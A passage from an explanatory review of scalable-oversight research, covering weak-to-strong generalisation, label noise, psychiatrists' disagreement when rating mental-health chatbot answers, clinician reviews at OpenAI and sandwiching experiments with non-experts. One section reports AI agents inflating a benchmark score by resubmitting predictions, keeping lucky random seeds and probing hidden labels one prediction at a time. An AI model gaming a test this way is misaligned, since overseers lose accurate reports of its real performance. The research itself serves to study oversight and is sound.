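*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, used a small language model instead of non-expert human raters to supervise a much larger model. The researchers trained the small model on correct labels for a task, such as deciding whether an answer to a science question is right, and had it label new examples. They then trained the large model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained a second copy of the large model on correct labels to show how well it could do with perfect supervision.

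Researchers call the small model the weak supervisor and the large one the strong student. Weak-to-strong generalisation means that the student ends up more accurate than its supervisor. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model on true labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on its labels 72%, and the strong model trained on true labels 80%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the strong model trained on weak labels is no better than the weak model, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true ones.

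PGR can be high even when the weak labels did not help. If the strong model would have scored 75% with no training on the task, and the weak labels brought it down to 74%, the PGR would still be 0.7, because the formula leaves out the strong model's score before this training.

### Results by type of task

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination, but the margin varied widely.

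| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's own confident predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student to write such answers, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

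On the language questions, the researchers got their best results by adding a term to the training objective that let the student keep its own confident predictions when they contradicted the weak label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The method assumes that the student's confident predictions are more reliable than the weak labels, which was a safe assumption when the student was so much larger than the supervisor.

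The preference task is the closest to RLHF, and it produced the worst results. Its "true" labels were also human preferences, so even a PGR of 1 would have meant matching what people liked, whether or not the answers were sound. This may partly explain the low score, since a model can use its knowledge of chemistry to answer a chemistry question, but not to predict which of two acceptable answers somebody preferred. Burns and colleagues do not explain why this task did worse. They also did not train a policy against the reward model, so the experiment did not test whether a policy would learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

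These figures are dated because the strongest student model was the 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers also offered their methods as proofs of concept rather than for deployment.

### Easy questions and difficult tests

Another option is to ask non-experts only about questions they can answer, and hope that the model carries the lesson over to the rest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this easy-to-hard generalisation with correctly labelled questions, mainly on the open model Llama 2. They compared training on easy questions with training on difficult ones, and used the untrained model as the baseline:

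supervision gap recovered = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on difficult − untrained)

All three scores are for difficult test questions. Easy training data usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap, sometimes with only ten examples in the prompt. For college science questions, eighth-grade science examples (age 13 or 14) recovered 74%, and third-grade examples (age 8 or 9) recovered 57%.

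Easy data can even be the better choice if experts mislabel difficult questions. Hase and colleagues assumed that difficult questions get wrong labels twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the difficult ones were wrong, training on the easy questions gave better results on the difficult test. They note that physicists who have or are studying for a PhD can get up to 40% of sufficiently specialised problems wrong, so a 20% error rate is plausible.

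Later work found narrower benefits. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked questions by how well thousands of language models had answered them, then split each dataset into ten difficulty levels. Training on one level helped less as the test questions got further from it in difficulty, and models sometimes scored lower than they had before training.

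Both results can be right, because the two teams measured difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that questions people consider easy span nearly all levels of difficulty for models. The "easy" training data in the earlier study therefore probably included many questions that were hard for models. Difficulty for people matters more to a developer who relies on non-experts, because it determines which labels are trustworthy.

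Training on easy examples doesn't always help with hard ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on chess puzzles that were easy for human players, and the models improved on average but did no better than untrained ones on the most difficult puzzles. The form of the question may matter too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy versions of a task usually helped with harder versions, but that transfer to a different representation of the same procedure was close to zero or negative. A model trained on exam questions about drug interactions might similarly fail to apply what it learned to a patient's rambling message, although these studies didn't test that.

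Hase and colleagues also could not rule out that their models had seen the test questions before. They had to use questions with reliable answers, which leaves out cases where even experts cannot label the data.

### What later researchers achieved

The basic effect also appears in open models, not only in OpenAI's private ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studied 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original language tasks, following an earlier reproduction. It attributes the gains to complementary knowledge. A student with 60% accuracy, trained on the labels of a supervisor with 70%, can reach 75% if each gets some questions right that the other gets wrong. If this explanation is right, a supervisor that makes the same mistakes as the student helps less than its accuracy suggests.

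*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that strong models picked up the supervisor's errors in mathematics. Throwing out the wrong labels could leave a poorer set of questions, and strong models trained on them then did badly on difficult questions. Improving both the labels and the questions gave a PGR of up to 1 on some models.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) covers the task where OpenAI had done worst, predicting preferences between chat answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and got a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000 according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

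That number should be heavily discounted, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and were in effect tuning their methods on the test. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others worked out the correct labels for individual questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while a second worked on mathematics but not coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production systems, accuracy rose by half a point, which is within the noise. They attribute this to the way they extracted the model's own judgements rather than to a fundamental limit. So far, the case for using weak labels in a commercial model rests on small experiments.

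Other researchers use no outside labels and instead look for answers that are consistent with what the model already represents. On small datasets, this has worked as well as training on correct labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) suspected that the usual test data made the task look too easy, because truth was the most noticeable difference between the answers. In one test, they gave models pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a note to a randomly chosen solution saying that a character agreed with it. In another, models had to sort political comments by factual accuracy when the comments also differed in political leaning.

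No method was reliable, and many picked up the most conspicuous feature, such as political leaning, whatever the prompt asked for. Training on easy examples did not reliably solve the problem either, but the easy examples in this study only compared the sizes of numbers, which is very different from judging political claims. The models were also small by today's standards and had to answer without reasoning first. Still, the results undermine the assumption that a model trained on imperfect labels will naturally learn to be correct. On the answers that Hosking and colleagues collected, a rule of favouring confident-sounding answers would have fitted the crowdworkers' labels rather well.

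### Random noise and systematic error

Optimists also point to image recognition, where neural networks can learn from labels that are mostly wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one, and accuracy stayed above 90%. Optimists argue that if networks can learn despite that much noise, biased human ratings should reduce a strong model's accuracy only slightly.

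Sceptics reply that human errors are regular, so a model can learn them. The rule that best predicts people's ratings includes their regular mistakes, and a more capable model should be better at finding that rule. Burns and colleagues accept this in principle, writing that with unlimited data, simply fitting the weak labels should produce perfect imitation and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero.

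The digit experiment works because the random labels cancel out. Out of every 101 labels for a given digit, about 11 are right and about 10 fall on each of the nine wrong digits, so the right label is still the most common. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that with enough data certain networks can reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of randomly corrupted labels is below

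(K − 1) / K

where K is the number of possible labels. For ten digits the limit is 90%. For a choice between two answers, which is what many RLHF raters face, it is 50%. Much of the famous tolerance comes from having many wrong labels for the errors to spread over.

Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favoured particular wrong digits. Their networks stayed accurate as long as the right label was still the most common by at least a small margin. But the noise depended only on which digit an image showed, not on the particular image. A medical misconception affects a recognisable kind of question, and on those questions the wrong label may be the most common one. The experiment gives no reason to expect a network to recover in that case, much as adding voters doesn't help a misinformed majority.

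However, those networks were trained from scratch, whereas a language model starts with knowledge that may contradict the labels. Burns and colleagues compared different kinds of error in such models while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. The student became much more accurate than its labels when they flipped labels at random, but it barely improved on the supervisor when the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, which let the student reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly.

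They then made the weak model's answers trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak model's opinion. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and the confidence method, which had reached around 0.8, fell to about 0.05. This test was artificial and extreme, but chatbot users often state their own opinion in the question, which gives a model a similar clue to what they will approve of.

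In the main experiments, by contrast, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller students did. This is the best evidence for the optimists, but it may not hold when the supervisors are people. Popular misconceptions appear throughout the text that language models learn from, so they may be easier for a student to predict than a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues list this difference among the main weaknesses of their analogy.

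*SIMIT* (2026) offers a way to measure the overlap between a supervisor's errors and a model's own:

δ = label error rate where the model is wrong − label error rate where the model is right

If raters mislabel 40% of the questions that the model gets wrong and 5% of those it gets right, the difference δ is 35 percentage points. Even frequent errors can leave the best solution unchanged if they are independent of the question, but errors concentrated on the model's own mistakes reinforce those mistakes. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models doing arithmetic tolerated random labels in up to 80% of the training data, but their own biased errors did more harm than random errors at a similar accuracy.

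By contrast, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) found that labels generated by the model worked better than randomly corrupted labels of equal accuracy, perhaps because they fitted the model's understanding of the task. That comparison used the labels as examples in a prompt, whereas the arithmetic models trained on their own output over several rounds, which can let errors build up. In both cases, label accuracy was not enough to predict how well the model would do.

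Even random errors do more harm in reinforcement learning than the digit experiment suggests. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found good results in mathematics when 60% of the training labels were wrong, but at 90% the model did worse than one trained on a single correct example. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that models trained on noisy labels did clearly worse than those trained on clean ones, and that five newer training algorithms made no significant difference.

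Strong models can tolerate random noise in their training labels, but not necessarily errors that raters share. Whether a model's prior knowledge can compensate for shared errors depends on whether the truth or the raters' mistakes are easier to learn from the labels. Researchers have not measured this for lay people judging medicine or law.

### The missing expert

The weak model that stood in for the non-expert was also unusually well prepared. Burns and colleagues had trained it on correct answers to the same task, and its confidence was usually a good guide to its accuracy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory that the method works well only if the supervisor is well calibrated in this way. Lay people may not be so well calibrated. In the skin cancer study by Xu and colleagues, explanations from a mistaken AI weakened the link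 between people's confidence and their accuracy.

Other parts of this research also depended on correct labels. Calculating the PGR requires them. On the language tasks, students often improved at first and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 0.15, but identifying that moment required correct labels. Anthropic's agents also found their methods by repeatedly checking their scores against hidden correct answers.

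Li and Cai (2026) show mathematically in *Accuracy Is Not Value* why some correct labels are necessary. A student filters out the supervisor's errors that it cannot represent and inherits the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both of two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Without correct labels, a developer may be unable to tell which situation applies, however much unlabelled data they have. The proofs cover a simple class of learners, not the full training of a language model, but the obstacle they describe is a lack of information, which a larger model alone would not fix.

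The number of correct labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how much their students differ, not on the size of the student's representation. Experts might therefore only have to check a sample while non-experts or weaker models label the rest.

A sample large enough to choose a supervisor can still be too small to catch a rare, dangerous error. If a model makes a particular mistake in one answer in a thousand, an expert who checks 300 random answers has a 74% chance of never seeing it. The expert would have to check about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and would still have to recognise it as a mistake.

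## Psychiatrists rating answers about mental health

Having experts check a sample works well only if different experts would flag the same answers, and in mental health they may not. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated the same chatbot answers and agreed only weakly.

The researchers wrote messages like those a troubled user might send. They covered ten kinds of risk, including suicide, delusions, eating disorders and ADHD, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. In one message the user admits to "drinking a ton more", while in a vaguer version the user says only that their after-work routine has become more "elaborate". Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 messages, giving 360 answers in total.

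The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scoring rubric and discussing practice examples. Each then rated all 360 answers alone, without knowing which model had written them, for a total of 1,080 annotations. Each annotation scored an answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight criteria. Two covered safety, one for how severe any harm could be and one for how likely it was. The other six were correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical next steps, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the answer explained the chatbot's limits and when to seek professional help.

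### Measuring agreement

The main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + leftover variance)

Variance between raters arises when one rater is stricter than another. The leftover variance covers everything else, such as two raters ranking the answers differently. The table uses invented scores for four answers.

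| Example | First rater | Second rater | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical scores | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 |
| Second rater one point stricter | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.77 |
| Equally strict, but the answers are more alike | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0.40 |
| Equal averages, different order | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 0.00 |

In the second row, the variance is 1.67 between answers and 0.5 between raters, with no residual variance, so the ICC is 1.67 / 2.17, or 0.77. In the third row, the second rater is still one point stricter, but the variance between answers is only 0.33, so the same strictness lowers the ICC to 0.40. In the last row, the raters give half the answers the same score and never differ by more than a point, but the ICC is zero because one rater's scores don't help predict the other's.

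### What the psychiatrists disagreed about

The ICC for single ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised reliability, but only to between 0.223 and 0.556. The table shows each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
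| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The gaps were mostly systematic. A gave a higher score than C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in only 15%. On boundaries, their average scores differed by 1.69 points, where the largest possible difference was four.

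But C gave the highest scores on the two harm factors, and in the study's rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm. C therefore seems to have found the answers safer than A and B did, though less empathetic and much worse at explaining the chatbot's limits. Jafari and colleagues instead interpret the high harm scores as C seeing more danger than the others.

The high harm scores also suggest few answers were dangerous. When nearly all answers score 4 or 5, small differences between raters can produce a low ICC, as in the third and fourth rows of the invented example. The study therefore shows more about how psychiatrists judge passable answers than about whether they would agree on a dangerous one.

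The researchers also used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares observed disagreement with the amount expected by chance. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance-level agreement scores 0. On boundaries, alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance. Jafari and colleagues attribute this to one psychiatrist scoring high when the others scored low, but a constant gap between raters is enough to make alpha negative. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, they differ every time, whereas two scores drawn at random from the whole pool would match about half the time. The boundaries scores were close to this pattern, as psychiatrist C gave 92% of the answers a 2, while psychiatrist A's scores ranged from 3 to 5.

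Suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed topics, accounting for seven of the ten answers with the widest disagreement. Scores for answers about suicide differed from their mean by an average of 0.598 points, compared with 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. According to the paper's abstract, disagreement was higher for suicide and self-harm than for any other category, but in its table hallucinations are slightly higher, at 0.602. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at about 0.14 points.

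### Three ideas of a good answer

In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked "could this hurt someone?" and generally passed answers that avoided harm, even if they did little else. B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold answer might make a person close the chat and not try again. C stressed cultural context and noted that a chatbot knows nothing about a user's isolation or access to care, so C gave a high boundaries score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A gave a high boundaries score if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

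C and A could both see whether an answer contained such a reminder, but they disagreed about whether it needed one. More time or clinical training would not settle that disagreement.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from incompatible clinical outlooks and that further discussion would not resolve it. Their evidence is strong for boundaries but weaker elsewhere. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the study cannot distinguish a "safety-first" outlook from a habit of marking generously. The researchers also used the interviews to look for explanations of patterns they had already found in the scores.

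The rubric may have caused some of the disagreement. It defined a score of 2 for boundaries as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, so an answer that had no disclaimer but made no diagnosis did not fit any level. If the rubric had asked about disclaimers and overstepping separately, the psychiatrists might have agreed on what the answer contained and disagreed only about how much it mattered.

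The boundaries scale also shows how an average can misrepresent every rater's view. Suppose psychiatrist A gives an answer a 4, for a clear statement of the chatbot's role, and psychiatrist C gives it a 2. Their average is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist thinks that describes the answer. A safety filter trained on such averages would learn a standard that none of the psychiatrists chose.

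Averaging is sometimes reasonable. If two psychiatrists each dislike the other's favourite reply but both find a third one acceptable, the average will favour the third, which may be what a cautious developer wants. RLHF, by contrast, can amplify the majority's preference. Suppose two psychiatrists in three prefer a warm reply without a disclaimer to a drier one with a disclaimer. With β at 0.25, as in the earlier examples, a model that initially gave each reply half the time would end up giving the majority's choice 94% of the time and the minority's only 6%.

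Comparisons cancel out strictness, because a rater who always scores one point lower still prefers the same answer. The ICC that Jafari and colleagues report counts strictness as disagreement. Another version, the consistency ICC, ignores strictness and would give a perfect score to both the second and third rows of the invented example. A consistency ICC higher than the ordinary one is a sign of systematic differences between raters (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019, *Intraclass correlation*). The psychiatrists' consistency ICC was not reported, but it would show more directly how well they agree on which answers are better. Because the published figures count strictness, they probably overstate the problem for preference training, though not for a filter that must pass or block each answer.

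### OpenAI's clinicians

OpenAI reported better agreement in October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which describes changes to how ChatGPT handles signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts and emotional dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI says more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped over several months, drawn from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal answers or advised on the general approach instead of rating answers.

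Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers in difficult conversations, comparing the new version of GPT-5 with earlier models. They agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. The table shows their ratings alongside results from OpenAI's automated tests, which used different conversations and a different earlier model.

| Subject | Answers clinicians rated | Fall in undesired answers since GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Answers failing automated tests, previous GPT-5 → new GPT-5 |
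|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 677 | 39% | 73% → 8% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% | 23% → 9% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% | 50% → 3% |

OpenAI also estimates that answers falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common in real use, compared with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The clinicians' figures are smaller, but they come from conversations OpenAI chose because models tend to fail on them. They are also relative falls, so the remaining risk depends on the starting rate. A 39% drop could mean that undesired answers went from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%.

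### Why the two results can both be right

Agreement of 71% to 77% seems much better than an ICC below 0.3, but it includes agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, another common measure, removes chance agreement with the same correction used earlier for OpenAI's contractors.

OpenAI does not report what share of answers its clinicians found undesirable, and kappa depends on that share. If each clinician found half the answers undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and OpenAI's figures would correspond to a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54. If each found one answer in five undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would fall to between 0.09 and 0.28, about as low as the psychiatrists' ICC. In a smaller study, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians agreed on 74% of 50 answers, for a kappa of 0.47.

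The questions also differed. OpenAI asked clinicians for one verdict, good or bad, so two who would have scored an answer 4 and 5 could both approve it. The Stanford psychiatrists gave eight separate scores, including one for boundaries, where A and C had different standards.

Clinicians can also agree that a model has improved while disagreeing about how many of its answers are unacceptable. Suppose a lenient clinician rejects 20% of the old model's answers and 12% of the new one's, while a strict clinician rejects 60% and then 36%. The rejection rate falls by 40% for both. They would still give opposite advice about whether the new model is safe enough to release, and the 40% figure alone isn't enough to decide that question.

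Two other panels suggest that agreement depends heavily on what clinicians are judging. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 488 ratings from 27 clinicians, who judged how concerning a chatbot's replies were. The ICC was 0.31, close to the highest figure from the Stanford psychiatrists.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, asked about more specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when needed. Six clinicians used a 30-item form to rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, reached 0.77. The simulated users ranged from no risk of suicide to immediate danger, and such variety also tends to raise agreement.

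Even then, in about 5% of cases where two clinicians rated the same chatbot behaviour, one called it best practice and the other said it had high potential for harm.

All six clinicians worked for the same company, Spring Health, and trained on the form together. Jafari and colleagues would object that such training can produce conformity instead of independent judgement. The objection has some force, because whoever writes a detailed form makes the contested decisions. If the form requires chatbots to remind users of their limits, clinicians will agree on whether a reminder appeared, even if one of them considers it unnecessary. The form does at least give a developer a written standard that other people can read and dispute.

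### Three raters and no patient

Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, cannot represent the profession. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that when the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, opinion was almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness. This makes it less likely that the original three were unusual, although the poll was uncontrolled and took place at a talk about disagreement. Each of the three rated every answer only once, so it is unknown how consistent their own ratings would be over time.

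The psychiatrists also judged single answers to invented messages. In a clinic, they would know the patient's history, see their face and be able to ask a follow-up question. B said that raters had to imagine the person receiving the answer, and each might imagine someone different. Some of the apparent difference in outlook may come from that guesswork. The study did not test whether a fuller history would have brought the scores closer.

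More information would probably not remove all of the disagreement. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of a standard diagnostic manual in which agreement between clinicians who examined the same patients ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

OpenAI has since tried to give the chatbot more of the missing history. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short, temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. Clinicians advised on when to create the notes and how long the model should use them. In the company's own tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39%.

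### Lay raters are not an equal substitute

The psychiatrists' disagreement in the Stanford study doesn't show that lay people would rate answers just as well, because the study had no lay raters. The psychiatrists also mostly disagreed about how good a tolerable answer was. The rubric's example of an answer deserving the worst score for correctness claims that cold plunges cure psychosis and tells the patient to stop taking medication. All three psychiatrists would presumably have rejected it. A lay rater might too, but would have more trouble with a subtler error about medication, and recognising such errors is the main reason to hire a psychiatrist.

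Lay raters might agree with each other more than the psychiatrists did, for example if most of them liked a warm reply that encourages a delusion. As with InstructGPT's contractors, high agreement would not make their ratings correct.

Direct evidence on lay raters comes from a related skill, judging empathic communication. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared three communication experts with crowdworkers on 200 conversations in which one person offered another support. Median agreement was 0.58 between two experts and 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts, on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 measures.

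Crowdworkers also made more basic mistakes. In one set of conversations, of the replies that the experts judged dismissive, 48% were seen as validating or understanding by at least one crowdworker. No two experts disagreed in that way. An hour of training did not bring another group of crowdworkers up to the experts' level.

Crowdworkers came closer than experts to how the people seeking support said they felt. On the six measures that allowed a comparison, median agreement with those people was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. Kumar and colleagues caution that both groups may have given generous ratings out of politeness. If the result is real, lay people can add to expert judgement of whether a reply feels supportive. But a reply that feels supportive may still be unsafe, as users' approval of GPT-4o's flattery showed.

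Disagreement among psychiatrists makes lay raters harder to assess. If a lay rater agrees with one psychiatrist but not another, the rater's "accuracy" score depends on which psychiatrist it is measured against. A fair test would use answers that all the psychiatrists reject, or cases with a known outcome.

### Keeping the judgements apart

Jafari and colleagues want developers to publish how well their experts agreed and which clinical outlooks shaped a model. They suggest averaging scores only on factors where agreement is adequate. For the other factors, raters would state their outlook before rating, and developers would store the scores separately. A model can then learn to predict each expert's judgement, so the developer can decide openly whose standard should count. A crisis hotline, for example, could give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits people in immediate danger.

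Choosing an outlook is harder for a general chatbot, which has to send one reply, often without knowing whether the user is curious or in crisis. How to build software that switches between outlooks during a conversation is still an open problem. Somebody still has to choose an outlook, though separate scores make that choice visible.

Disagreement can also serve as a warning. If a system predicts that psychiatrists would disagree about a reply, it could respond more cautiously or pass the case to a person. That could help with suicide and psychosis, where disagreement was widest, but caution can also do harm. Ending a supportive conversation may be most harmful to people who have no other help.

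Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, address a different problem, questions that span more fields than any one expert knows. Their method asks each specialist only to confirm or rule out the option in their own field. A cardiologist might be sure that a case is not heart disease without knowing what it is. For a multiple-choice question with K options, if specialists are equally likely to rule out any of the wrong ones, the model's accuracy is

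accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

where q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option. With four options and q at 90%, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. This makes sense because a model that is wrong 30% of the time will pick the ruled-out option in a third of those cases, or 10% of the time overall.

Ruling out one option gives less information than identifying the right answer, so the method needs more labels. With four options and a model that is right 70% of the time, it needs almost four times as many for the same precision. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it needs 71 times as many.

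The method worked in tests for estimating accuracy and for guiding an automated search for better AI systems. On a set of medical abstracts, it estimated a model's accuracy at 69%, compared with 70% from ordinary labels. But Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' verdicts from known answers, so their tests did not include real specialists, who can hesitate, make mistakes or disagree.

The formula also does not apply to open-ended advice, which has no fixed list of options. A looser version might still help, with a pharmacist checking the doses in a reply and a psychiatrist checking how it handles suicide risk. That would catch errors that a single expert might miss, but it would not settle disagreements between experts in the same field. If every psychiatrist could have vetoed replies that fell short of their own standard on boundaries, C would have blocked almost all of the 360 answers,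 including many that A considered good.

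## Non-experts helped by AI: chat assistance and debate

Experts are expensive, and the psychiatrists' ratings showed that experts don't always agree. Some researchers have therefore tried to make non-experts better judges by giving them an AI system to question. But that system is often the model they are judging, or a similar one, so its answers may justify its own mistakes.

### Sandwiching

Testing whether AI helps non-experts requires people who can't reliably answer the questions alone and someone else who can mark their answers. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more about the task than the non-experts but less than the experts.

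*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines three roles. The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but lack some knowledge or skill needed to do it or check it. The model has most of that knowledge but doesn't reliably use it to give good answers. The experts take part only at the end, when they assess what the non-experts achieved.

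Cotra's example was medical advice. GPT-3 had absorbed more medical research than any clinician could read, along with a great deal of outdated and mistaken writing. Cotra asked whether people with no medical training could get it to give only appropriate advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical book. They might, for instance, ask each question in many different ways and accept only answers that stayed the same and came with sensible evidence. Clinicians would then mark the results, and if the method had failed, the non-experts would try another. The eventual aim is a method that works the first time, so that people can rely on it where no expert can check the answers.

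The full design compares a model supervised by non-experts with one supervised by experts. This comparison would come close to answering whether non-experts can stand in for experts, but experiments so far have mostly used simpler versions.

### Chatting with a model

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, made two simplifications. Their participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other was QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used. Participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it. They could not search the web.

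| | Specialist exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People with the model beat both the model alone and people alone. Individually, they closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions, and 63% on the reading questions. The 55% figure is approximate because the expert score on the exam questions is a guess at what a committee of specialists would get.

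Participants also became more confident, but their confidence exceeded their accuracy. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, their combined vote reached the highest confidence the scale allowed, 99%, but it was right on only 81% of those 84. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible because they didn't know enough to challenge them. Bowman and colleagues concluded that their results did not justify using the method where the stakes are high.

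Two design choices may also have made the method look more effective than it is. The researchers revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which ways of questioning the model worked, although their accuracy barely improved. The researchers also excluded the best performer in each group, who had scored 84% and 89% without help. This was reasonable because the design requires people who know less than the model, but doing so made it harder to observe cases where the model's help does no good.

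### Answering what you know

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these conversations and suggested a simpler explanation for the exam results. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

A rough calculation suggests that this could explain the whole gain. The exam questions had four options, so a person who scores 57% alone might know 43% of the answers and guess the others. If that person keeps the known answers and takes the model's answer everywhere else, and the model is right 57% of the time there too, the combined score is

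0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

which matches the 75% that participants actually scored. Nobody would have had to catch the model in a mistake on a subject they didn't already know. The same calculation for the reading questions gives 72%, about five points below the real score. That makes sense, because participants could ask the model for a quotation and then look for it in the story.

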